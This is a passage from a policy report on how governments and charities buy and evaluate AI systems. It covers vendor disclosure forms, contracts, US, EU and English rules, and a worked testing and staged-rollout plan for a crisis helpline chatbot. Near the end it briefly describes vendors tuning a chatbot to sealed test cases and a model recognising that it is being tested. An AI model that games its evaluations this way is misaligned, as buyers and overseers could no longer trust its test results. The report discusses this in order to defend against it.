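Some cities had closed part of the gap. One sent even donations through its central purchasing review, and three had set up a separate AI review that could cover free and cheap tools. These reviews worked best when the reviewers could refuse a purchase. In one such city, a vendor called basic information about its model's performance "proprietary", and the technology director rejected the product. In cities where reviewers lacked that power, many purchases went ahead even though the vendor hadn't met the city's standards.

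New AI features added to existing software are the hardest to control because a city may depend on that software. Some vendors refused to let cities opt out, and employees in several cities struggled to switch off AI features in office software they needed. One city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker, but few organizations could drop their patient records software.

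### What vendors disclose on a standard form

The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 American public bodies, tries to make it easier to question vendors. Its AI FactSheet is a standard form with 23 open-ended questions on topics such as the system's purpose, training data and performance. The coalition publishes completed forms in a searchable registry. Vendors must complete a form to join the coalition.

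In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) examined 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public bodies. Two researchers scored the answers on a three-point scale from minimal to substantive.

Vendors were best at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 got the top score for describing uses and limits. But 21 gave no performance results, and 18 of those mentioned a measure, such as accuracy, without giving a number. Those that reported results often gave a single overall score and described the test data only as "internal" or "proprietary". None had used a public dataset, so a buyer couldn't compare two products on the same test. Twenty-two of the 39 got the lowest score for their answers about training data.

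One vendor reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". A buyer would need to know who wrote the questions, how many there were, who marked the answers and how serious the mistakes in the other 10% were.

The vendors understandably treated the form as marketing. The registry displays products to potential customers, and a FactSheet may be the first thing they read about one. One vendor wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on it. Some answered questions about performance with business benefits, such as a 70 to 90 percent reduction in the time it takes to write a report. That may interest a buyer, but it doesn't show whether the reports are accurate.

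Vendors were also reluctant to give details because they expected rivals to read whatever they wrote, either in the registry or through a public records request. Some couldn't have answered fully anyway. They had built their product on another company's model and didn't know how it had been trained, so a form filled out only by the vendor would miss that information.

Not all the buyers wanted technical evidence either. One finance specialist cared about whether the AI solved the problem, not how it worked. Others wanted evidence but couldn't judge it. A privacy specialist in the earlier study of cities said her department asked vendors for performance figures but couldn't tell whether the answers were good. The coalition mainly checks that each form is complete, not that the answers are accurate, so a form's inclusion in the registry isn't a sign of quality.

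Kuehnert and colleagues still think the FactSheet is useful for starting a conversation. One vendor wrote that it managed bias through "a mandatory human review process". A buyer can then ask who reviews the outputs, how many they read and how often they change one. Vendors may also say more in private once they trust the buyer. The researchers advise the coalition not to certify products based on FactSheets alone, and advise governments to combine FactSheets with independent audits, pilots or tests of their own.

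This seems right, though the 39 forms can't show how much those vendors disclosed later in negotiations. The form would be more useful if buyers treated a missing result as a reason to test the product.

### What a contract can put out of reach

A buyer that finds a fault may not be allowed to fix it. Many colleges buy early warning systems, which predict which students are likely to drop out so that advisers can contact them. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) says that vendor contracts generally bar the college from inspecting or changing the model or the way the vendor trains it. The college sees only a score for each student, which it can adjust.

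The researchers tested whether such adjustments could correct unfair results. They couldn't experiment on a vendor's live product, so they built a replica with records from a public college in Ontario and treated it as locked. They applied six methods for making scores fairer and checked the results on 42,138 student records kept out of training. The table shows how two of the methods affected the system's sensitivity, which here means the share of struggling students it flagged.

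| Group | Method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| International students | Favours the smaller group | 44% | 23% |
| Women | Evens out results between women and men | 44% | 16% |
| Men | Evens out results between women and men | 59% | 27% |

The first method treated the smaller group as disadvantaged and changed 706 predictions in its favour. But that group was international students, and the model was already more likely to predict success for them. The changes moved more of them off the advisers' list, including many who needed help. The second method nearly eliminated the gap between women and men in how often the system correctly cleared students who would succeed, but it did so by clearing many more students of both sexes, whether or not they were struggling. A college that looked only at the fairness measure would have seen an improvement.

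These figures come from a replica at one college, and the researchers don't expect the exact rates to apply elsewhere. They also simulated the contract's limits instead of analysing a set of contracts. The study is better evidence that outside adjustments can backfire than of what vendors' contracts usually contain.

A buyer can measure how well a locked model works, as University of Michigan researchers did with Epic's alert. This requires the system's outputs and the buyer's own records of outcomes, but vendors don't always cooperate. Johnson and colleagues heard of vendors that refused to give cities data collected on their own residents, or to break accuracy down by demographic group. One city had to invent its own measures for a gunshot detector because the vendor offered neither results nor advice on how to get them. A contractual right to audit may not be enough, since earlier research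 cited by McConvey and colleagues found that technical complexity and restricted access often make such rights useless.

Some of these limits are commercial choices that a vendor can change. For example, hospitals can train Epic's newer sepsis model locally, which gives them a way to improve a weak result as well as measure it.

### Who must test, and whether failure blocks use

Regulators can use consumer protection law to punish a vendor for an untested claim, as the FTC did with DoNotPay, but only after customers have paid. The rules and guidance below apply earlier. The first four are binding on the organizations they cover, and the last two are voluntary.

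| Rule or guidance | Who tests or assesses | What they examine | Whether failure blocks use |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-21, for US federal agencies | The agency | Likely real-world results of "high-impact" AI | Yes, if the agency skips a required step, but there is no set pass mark |
| M-25-22, for US federal purchases | The agency and vendor, as the contract provides | Performance, including before the contract is awarded | Depends on the contract |
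| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Mainly the vendor | Measures and thresholds chosen in advance | Yes, a system that doesn't meet the requirements can't lawfully go on sale |
| DCB0129 and DCB0160, for health IT in England | The manufacturer, then the health organization | Hazards to patients | Yes, if the organization judges the remaining risk unacceptable |
| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI guidance | The hospital | Whether a tool suits its patients and setting | No |
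| IEEE 3119-2025 | The buyer | The vendor and its product | Only if the buyer decides so |

None of them sets a minimum sensitivity or a maximum rate of dangerous errors for a particular job. That is partly unavoidable, because a rule that covers both office software and cancer screening can't set one number for both. So someone in each organization still has to decide what result is good enough.

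### The US federal memoranda

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies' spending, issued two memoranda on AI in April 2025. The first is M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Executive Office of the President, 2025). Its strictest requirements cover high-impact AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect people's rights or safety.

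Before using such a system, an agency must test it in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes. If the vendor won't share the model, the agency must test it another way, such as by sending the system questions and studying its answers, or by giving the vendor test data and getting the results back. Sending questions is safer, because a vendor that has the test data could adjust its product to do well on it. The memo separately encourages agencies to check that vendors aren't doing this.

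The agency must also write an impact assessment that compares the AI with the existing process. An agency reviewer who did not help develop the system looks for gaps, and an official signs to accept the risk. After launch, the agency must monitor the system, train its operators and, where appropriate, let people appeal to a human. If it hasn't completed these steps, it must stop using the AI. The agency must also have a plan to suspend a system that performs badly, but the agency decides what counts as performing badly.

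The memo exempts small, short pilots if the agency's chief AI officer approves them, and that officer can waive a requirement that would increase risk or seriously obstruct the agency's work. The memo also excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so the original Tessa would not have counted as AI, though the generative feature that Cass added would have. In any case, the memo doesn't bind cities, state courts, private companies or charities such as NEDA.

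Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes what happened when reporters contacted 28 of them:

- The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance fields for 90 high-impact uses, including tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams. It withdrew four others from active use.
- NASA told reporters that its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its own inventory showed that the independent review wasn't finished.
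- The Department of Energy relabelled two versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant as not high-impact, which exempted them from the requirements.
- The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Health and Human Services, Transportation and Commerce neither answered nor posted an updated inventory.

Veterans Affairs' four withdrawals suggest that the rule can take systems out of use, though the reporters didn't establish why the department withdrew them. Energy's relabelling shows how much compliance depends on the definition. Energy may well have been right to relabel, since an office assistant is seldom the main basis for a decision about someone's safety, but an agency that is behind on its testing can also comply by changing a system's label.

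In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, which sets federal hiring policy, advised that AI used to support the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the stricter category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). But a busy recruiter might follow an AI's ranking almost every time, and then the ranking would in effect be the decision rather than support for it.

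The second memo, M-25-22, is OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), which covers purchasing. It applies to requests for bids issued after 1 October 2025, except for national security purchases, according to Mondaq's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. An agency must decide at the outset whether it is buying high-impact AI. Its requests and contracts must cover performance validation and testing before the award, which would prevent the seven cities' problem of signing first and testing later. They must also protect the agency from being locked in to one vendor and restrict the use of non-public government data to train commercial systems. The OECD's *OMB AI Acquisition Guidance (M-25-22)* (2026) notes that the memo also includes a "Buy American" provision.

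A White House list of memoranda that runs to late June 2026 includes both memos and shows no replacement for either. But buyers may struggle to apply them. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) found that under the Biden administration's earlier guidance, agencies and vendors had trouble working out when in a purchase to assess the risks. An assessment after the contract is signed can still stop the agency from using the system, but by then the agency has already committed money.

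The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, also has newer contract terms specific to AI. Robles (2026) reported in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* that they were due to take effect on 19 October 2026, with some changes that industry groups had requested. A June draft divided duties among four kinds of supplier, including the developer of the language model and the company that builds it into a product. This could help with the problem FactSheet vendors described of not knowing how another company had built their model. However, Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* points out that the draft still made contractors responsible for AI companies that might have no contract with the government and might not know they were supplying it.

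### Rules in Europe and in health care

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes the provider, usually the vendor, responsible for most of the testing. Its list of high-risk uses includes software that classifies emergency calls or triages emergency patients, so a system like Copenhagen's would probably count as high-risk. The provider must test the system against measures and thresholds set in advance and complete a formal assessment before sale. A substantial modification requires a new assessment.

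The deployer's duties are lighter. It must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and suspend it if it has reason to think the system is putting people at risk. Public bodies must also assess the likely effects on people's rights before first use. But the Act doesn't require a deployer to measure the system's accuracy on its own callers or patients. Most customer service chatbots aren't high-risk, and the main duty for them is to tell customers they are talking to a machine.

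The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most duties on high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as emergency triage and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An organization buying one of these systems should confirm the current date before signing.

England divides safety work more evenly between manufacturers and health organizations. DCB0129 requires the manufacturer of a health IT system to identify how the system could harm patients and show what it has done to reduce each risk. DCB0160 requires the health organization to do the same for its own use of the system. Both must appoint a clinical safety officer who is a registered clinician, keep a hazard log, and write a safety case.

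This would suit a hospital buying a sepsis alert, because the hospital would have to consider what happens to patients the alert misses and what nurses do after many false alarms. But the standards cover health IT in general and don't require a test of accuracy on local patients. A hospital could list "alert fails to detect sepsis" as a hazard, name doctors' judgement as the safeguard, and never find out how many cases the alert misses.

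In the United States, the Joint Commission, which accredits most hospitals, published guidance on AI with the Coalition for Health AI in September 2025. It recommends that hospitals ask vendors how they tested a tool, check that it suits local patients, monitor its performance and report safety problems confidentially. Hospitals can ignore the guidance without losing their accreditation. It could still lead to more checking, since many hospitals in the national survey hadn't checked all of their models, and an accreditor's advice is a reason to budget for that work.

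The engineering association IEEE's standard 3119-2025 is the only one of the six written specifically as a guide to buying AI for any public purpose. It covers, in order, defining the problem, evaluating the vendor and the product, and negotiating and monitoring the contract. Starting with the problem might have helped Commonwealth Bank choose a better measure than its count of calls. But the standard is voluntary, and because it describes a process, a buyer can follow every step and still accept a weak test.

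### Laws that take the decision away

Since August 2025, Illinois law has barred anyone in the state from using AI to provide therapy or make therapeutic decisions, so organizations there no longer decide whether a system is ready for that role. Licensed professionals can still use AI for administrative work, such as scheduling and preparing notes. The state can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

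A ban is simple to apply, and it protects patients from clinics that would accept a vendor's claims without checking them. It also applies regardless of the evidence. Even if a large randomised trial showed that patients did better with a chatbot, a clinic in Illinois couldn't hand therapy to one until legislators changed the law. Utah, by contrast, let Doctronic's AI renew prescriptions.

The Illinois ban also depends on what counts as therapy. The law exempts peer support and self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy. A charity in NEDA's position could argue that a chatbot like Tessa only delivers a self-help course. If a court agreed, the law wouldn't require the charity to test the chatbot.

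## What an evaluation standard for purchasing could contain

Where the law allows an organization to hand a role to AI, existing rules mostly let the organization decide what test result is good enough. It can set that threshold in the contract, before it depends on the system. Suppose a crisis helpline has 30,000 text conversations a year and wants a generative chatbot to take over some of them. Published proposals supply many of the terms the helpline's contract would need, but they don't define serious harm or set the number of conversations to test.

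### Describing the role and its users

Holmes and colleagues describe a method for deciding what to measure, which they call context specification. The organization gathers what it knows about the work from documents and from the people who do it, depend on it or answer for it. It groups their concerns, defines each one precisely and works out how the system could affect it. It records the results in a short context brief, which also lists the decisions ahead, what is still uncertain and what evidence would help. AI can extract facts from written policies, but the organization usually learns about informal workarounds and time pressure only by talking with staff.

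For the helpline, part of the brief might look like this:

| Concern | What to measure | Source of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Will it notice someone who only hints at danger? | Sensitivity to indirect signs | Role-played conversations |
| Will it create more work for counsellors? | Staff hours, including repeat contacts | Limited pilot |
| Will counsellors get the blame for its mistakes? | Whether they had the time and information to step in | Logs and interviews |
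| Can users reach a person? | Time from request to a counsellor's reply | Role-plays and pilot |

Holmes and colleagues' rail company example includes the concerns about extra work and blame. The other two concerns follow from the helpline cases.

The helpline should also ask its counsellors to note everything they do during a week of shifts. It can then record whether the chatbot, a counsellor or a supervisor will take over each duty. Any duty left unassigned would no longer be done after the handover. The same week's contacts would show who uses the service, including how many are children or in immediate danger.

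Holmes and colleagues have demonstrated the method only on a hypothetical case, and they warn that many organizations lack the skills or up-to-date documents it requires. The method also doesn't determine what score the helpline should demand.

### Judging the organization separately from the chatbot

A good chatbot can still be unsafe if nobody is available when it asks for help. Legara, Jose and Martinez (2026), in *Beyond Model Readiness*, propose assessing the organization separately, on five conditions: its approvals and working practices, its data, its capacity for human oversight, its funding after the pilot, and its legal position.

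The list came from two projects in a large public school system. One estimated children's body measurements from photographs to find children who might need a referral. The team collected data and began building the model within two months, but extending data collection to more schools took more than six months longer because of approvals and coordination. The other project analysed children's speech for signs of learning difficulties. Before it could expand, reviewers required referral routes, limits on who could see a child's score, and safeguards against stigmatising labels.

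A missing condition may block the system, restrict it to a pilot or only call for monitoring. If the helpline has no counsellor on duty overnight, for example, it shouldn't run the chatbot overnight, however well the chatbot did in tests. Legara and colleagues set no cutoffs, and two projects are too few to show that their list predicts success. But the assessment takes little effort, and it might have prompted NEDA to ask where Tessa's users would go once the helpline closed.

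### What existing contract terms cover

The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) require the vendor to test its system against measures and "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance, and to do so in the buyer's environment if asked. They also provide for a stop button, automatic logs and a yearly audit. But the annex for required accuracy is blank, so each buyer has to fill in the number. The blog post *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement* criticises the clauses for containing no substantive requirements of their own.

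The Australian Digital Transformation Agency's *AI Contract Template (Cloud version)* gives the buyer its own control for stopping the system and requires the vendor to report incidents immediately. The buyer can end the contract if the system fails an acceptance test. The terms for customised systems, but not those for off-the-shelf products, include an optional clause requiring the vendor to keep earlier versions and restore one on request.

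The Executive Office of the President's *Memo 25-22* (M-25-22, 2025), on US government purchasing, requires agencies to use evaluation data they define themselves. It advises them to keep that data from the vendor and make it as close as possible to real use. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026), a guide for organizations outside the EU, also lists support for leaving a vendor among its contract terms.

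The table combines these terms into a standard for the helpline and marks the parts that are inferences from the cases.

| Part | What the contract would require | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Whole role | Somebody responsible for every duty | Holmes and colleagues; the list of duties is an inference from NEDA |
| Users | Separate results for people at most risk | European Commission; singling out those at most risk is an inference |
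| Human baseline | Counsellors face the same test cases | Inference from the Dutch triage study |
| Severity classes | A definition of serious harm before testing | Inference from several cases |
| Independent tests | Cases the vendor has not seen | M-25-22; using counsellors as writers is an inference |
| Silent trial | A check on live conversations without acting on the output | *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* |
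| Staged handover | A gate before each increase in authority | Legara and colleagues; the numbers are an inference |
| Change control | Approval and a new test before an update | Abbasi and colleagues and M-25-22 |
| Transcript review | Complete logs and independent readers | Digital Transformation Agency for logs; the readers are an inference from Tessa |
| Stop conditions | A stop control and numerical triggers | European Commission for the control; the triggers are an inference |
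| Way back to people | Enough counsellors to resume the service | *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* for exit support; the staffing is an inference |
| Incident reporting | Immediate reports, including near misses | Digital Transformation Agency |

### Defining harm and designing the tests

The helpline could call a conversation seriously harmful if someone who relied on it could plausibly die or suffer lasting injury as a result. Encouraging a person with anorexia to fast would count, and so would failing to alert a counsellor to a suicide plan. A wrong address for a support group would normally be classed as moderate, and a clumsy phrase as minor. Reviewers should judge what the conversation could have caused, because the helpline often won't learn what the person did next.

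The same approach suits incident reports. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Australian Government AI technical standard* (2025) defines an incident as something that leads to harm, but the agency's contract template also covers hazards. The template also has optional wording for harmful outputs, which a helpline should make compulsory.

Experienced counsellors and former users could write the test cases, and trained actors could act them out with the AI system. The same actors should also contact the helpline's counsellors to establish the human baseline. If the counsellors do badly, matching them isn't enough, so the contract also needs a fixed minimum.

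*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends a sealed set of cases that nobody used in development, and assessors who don't know which system they are marking. It also warns against relying on an AI judge that helped to tune the system. In one study it cites, a new instruction reduced unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 percentage points as measured by one AI judge, but by only 13.1 points as measured by a second judge built on another family of models. The tested models' diagnostic accuracy also fell by 2 to 58 points.

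In a silent trial, the chatbot could read live conversations and flag danger without anyone seeing the flags. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026) suggests recording where a system would have passed a case to a person and how often it disagreed with staff. The paper also cautions that a successful silent run doesn't by itself justify going live.

An AI system can keep running silently for some users after launch. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes how Penda Health, a Kenyan clinic group, gave an AI assistant to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. The software ran silently for the others, so Penda could compare what the two groups did in situations where the software would normally show an alert.

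### How many conversations to review

The helpline wants 95% confidence that seriously harmful conversations occur less than once in 1,000. This means designing a test that a chatbot with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or worse would have at most a 5% chance of passing. If the helpline allows no failures, the rule of three gives about 3,000 conversations. If it allows one, it needs the smallest *n* for which

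(1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05, where *p* = 0.001.

The first term is the chance of no failures and the second is the chance of exactly one. The answer is about 4,750. Adding a term for two failures raises it to about 6,300.

The hours below are based on a reviewer spending ten minutes on each conversation and a second reviewer rereading one in five. Tessa's reviewers worked much faster, but they were looking for faulty replies to a script, and a crisis conversation needs closer reading.

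| Failures allowed | Conversations | Reviewer hours | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 2,000 | Chance of passing if it is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 600 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 4,750 | 950 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 1,260 | 39% | 97% |

An excellent chatbot, with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, would fail the shortest test about a quarter of the time. Allowing one failure is a reasonable compromise, but the helpline must choose the test size before it starts. If it began with 3,000 conversations and moved to the next size each time the chatbot failed the test, a chatbot exactly at the limit would have about a 9% chance of passing instead of 5%.

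Reviewers also miss some harmful conversations. The helpline could mix known harmful conversations into their reading and count how many they catch. If they catch 90%, the helpline would need about 5,300 conversations instead of 4,750 to support the same claim.

The test provides much less evidence about people in danger. If they make up 2% of users, 4,750 conversations would include only 95 of them. Even with no failures among those 95, their true failure rate could be about 3%. The helpline therefore needs a separate test with high-risk cases. If that test produced no failures in 300 role-plays, the upper limit on the failure rate would be about 1% for the kinds of cases the actors play.

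### A gate for each stage

All the numbers in these gates are suggestions for this invented helpline.

| Stage | What happens | Gate for the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | The helpline assigns every duty and records the chatbot's version | A counsellor is on duty whenever the chatbot will run |
| Role-play | Actors hold 300 high-risk conversations with the chatbot and 100 with counsellors | No seriously harmful conversation with the chatbot, which also notices danger at least as often as the counsellors |
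| Silent trial | The chatbot flags danger in live conversations for eight weeks | It catches at least 90% of the cases that independent reviewers identify |
| Supervised replies | A counsellor approves or rewrites every reply before the user sees it, in 4,750 conversations | At most one conversation contains a seriously harmful draft |
| Limited release | The chatbot answers alone in a tenth of conversations for three months, and reviewers read them all within a day | No serious harm, and 95% of users who ask for a person reach one within two minutes |
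| Normal use | Reviewers read 250 random conversations a month | The helpline widens use only after another review |

If the helpline used supervised replies in a random half of its conversations, that stage would take almost four months and need about one and a half full-time reviewers. Supervision protects users from bad drafts, but a counsellor who corrects one reply also influences the rest of the conversation. The chatbot may therefore do worse without supervision, so reviewers need to read every conversation in the limited release.

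The monthly sample would usually miss a slight decline. But if the failure rate jumped to 1 in 100, reviewers would have a 92% chance of seeing at least one failure in the first month.

After a single seriously harmful conversation, the helpline should stop using the chatbot for that subject until it understands the cause. One such conversation shouldn't automatically end the contract, since even a chatbot with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would fail about three times in 30,000 conversations. If reviewers find two failures in a block of 1,000 conversations, the helpline could return to supervising the chatbot's replies on all subjects. *The urban right to AI* (2026), which proposes contract terms for AI in public spaces, recommends naming the office with authority to pause or end a system's use. At the helpline, the supervisor on duty at night should also have that authority.

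A stop button is useful only if people can take over. If the chatbot handled 15,000 conversations a year and each would take a counsellor half an hour, the helpline would need about 20 extra counsellor hours a day to replace it. Under the Australian template's terms for customised systems, the vendor must contact the buyer to find a solution if stopping the system would cause worse, irreversible harm. A helpline that had dismissed its counsellors could face that situation.

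### When the vendor changes the model

Suppose the vendor announces in March that the chatbot will move to a new model in June. The helpline would keep the old model running while it tested the new one with another round of role-plays and supervised replies. That would take roughly 1,160 hours of acting and reviewing, and the new model probably wouldn't pass before autumn. If the old model became unavailable in June, the helpline would have to use the new one only for supervised replies until it passed.

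Some contract terms would not guarantee this new test. The Australian template requires approval for a change that breaks the buyer's stated requirements for the model, such as country of origin, ownership or data location. The helpline would need to add the exact model version to those requirements. The European clauses require a new assessment after a "substantial modification", so a vendor could treat an upgrade as routine, as Cass apparently did with Tessa. M-25-22 only encourages agencies to require that new versions meet performance standards before release.

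*Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) warns that purchasing teams may treat major model changes as ordinary software updates and skip the necessary checks.

Some changes don't need the full process. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* suggests a blinded comparison and a monitored rollout may be enough for a narrow, low-risk change. Correcting a phone number would qualify. The helpline should decide which changes qualify. The vendor should record the model version with every reply so the helpline can check for changes it didn't approve.

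If the vendor changed models every six months, the helpline would be testing almost continuously. *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (2026) recommends putting the update schedule and its costs in the contract. The helpline could require the vendor to pay for each new test, or to keep a version available for at least two years, though a vendor that rents its model from another company may be unable to promise that availability.

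### Whether small charities could afford it

The helpline would need about 1,230 hours for role-plays and review before the limited release. At an assumed $40 an hour, that would cost roughly $49,000, not counting the silent trial or the counsellors' time. Many charities couldn't afford this. Learning how to buy AI also takes time, since the IEEE (2025) purchasing standard is 177 pages.

Ten helplines could share the work, each supplying 475 of the 4,750 supervised conversations, which would take 95 reviewer hours per helpline. But pooling can conceal a problem at one of them. Suppose a chatbot fails once in 200 conversations at an eating disorders helpline and never at the other nine. Its average failure rate would be 1 in 2,000, and it would pass the shared test 31% of the time, even though the rate at one helpline was five times the agreed limit. The eating disorders helpline would have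 a 91% chance of seeing at least one failure in its 475 conversations. Each helpline should therefore check its own results as well.

A charity could also give the chatbot a less risky job. The European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* come in a full version for high-risk AI and a light one for other uses. A rule-based chatbot that only gives opening hours and phone numbers could have a much shorter test, because staff can read every possible reply. A suicidal person may still write to it, so even the simplest version needs a reliable way to reach a counsellor.

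### Whether vendors would agree

A federal agency can insist on strict terms more easily than a charity using a free product. Vendors may refuse to freeze a version, share complete logs or pay for new tests. Charities could negotiate together, or a large funder could make the terms a condition of its grants. M-25-22 calls for a shared collection of contract clauses and negotiated prices, but only executive branch agencies can use it.

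Joint purchasing would give charities more influence, but it could lead them all to depend on one chatbot. If that chatbot failed, every helpline would need extra counsellors on the same day. A charity could instead download a model and run it unchanged, but it would then need technical staff to do the vendor's work.

If no vendor accepts the terms, the helpline can keep having a counsellor approve every reply. This would save less money than letting the chatbot work alone, but the helpline would still get some use from it.

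### Whether vendors could prepare for the tests

A sealed test may not stay sealed after the helpline first uses it, because if the chatbot runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor receives every test message. The contract can forbid the vendor from training on those messages, but the helpline would struggle to detect a violation.

The helpline could replace a third of its cases before each new test and compare scores on the old and new ones. If a chatbot did much better on the old cases, the vendor might have tuned it to them, or the new cases might be harder. Writing new cases adds to the cost. It also wouldn't stop a model from recognising a test by the way people write, so the helpline would still need to review real conversations.

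### Whether strict gates would deny people help

Suppose the helpline leaves 5,000 people a year without an answer. A chatbot might help 1,500 of them and seriously harm ten, a rate of 1 in 500. It would fail the test. Delaying it by a year would spare those ten people but leave the 1,500 without help. If the chatbot would have prevented more deaths among the 1,500 than it caused among the ten, the delay would do more harm than good.

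A helpline with many unanswered contacts could reasonably choose a looser limit than 1 in 1,000. It could also offer the chatbot earlier to people who would otherwise get no reply. If it chose these people by lottery and followed up with everyone who agreed, it could learn whether those who got the chatbot were better off.

This answer has serious weaknesses. The people who most need help may be the hardest to follow up, and some would be too distressed to give meaningful consent. The helpline also probably doesn't know what callers do when no one answers. Some may find another helpline, and others may turn to a general-purpose chatbot that has passed none of these gates. Until the helpline finds out, it can't tell whether a strict limit protects those people or leaves them with something worse.
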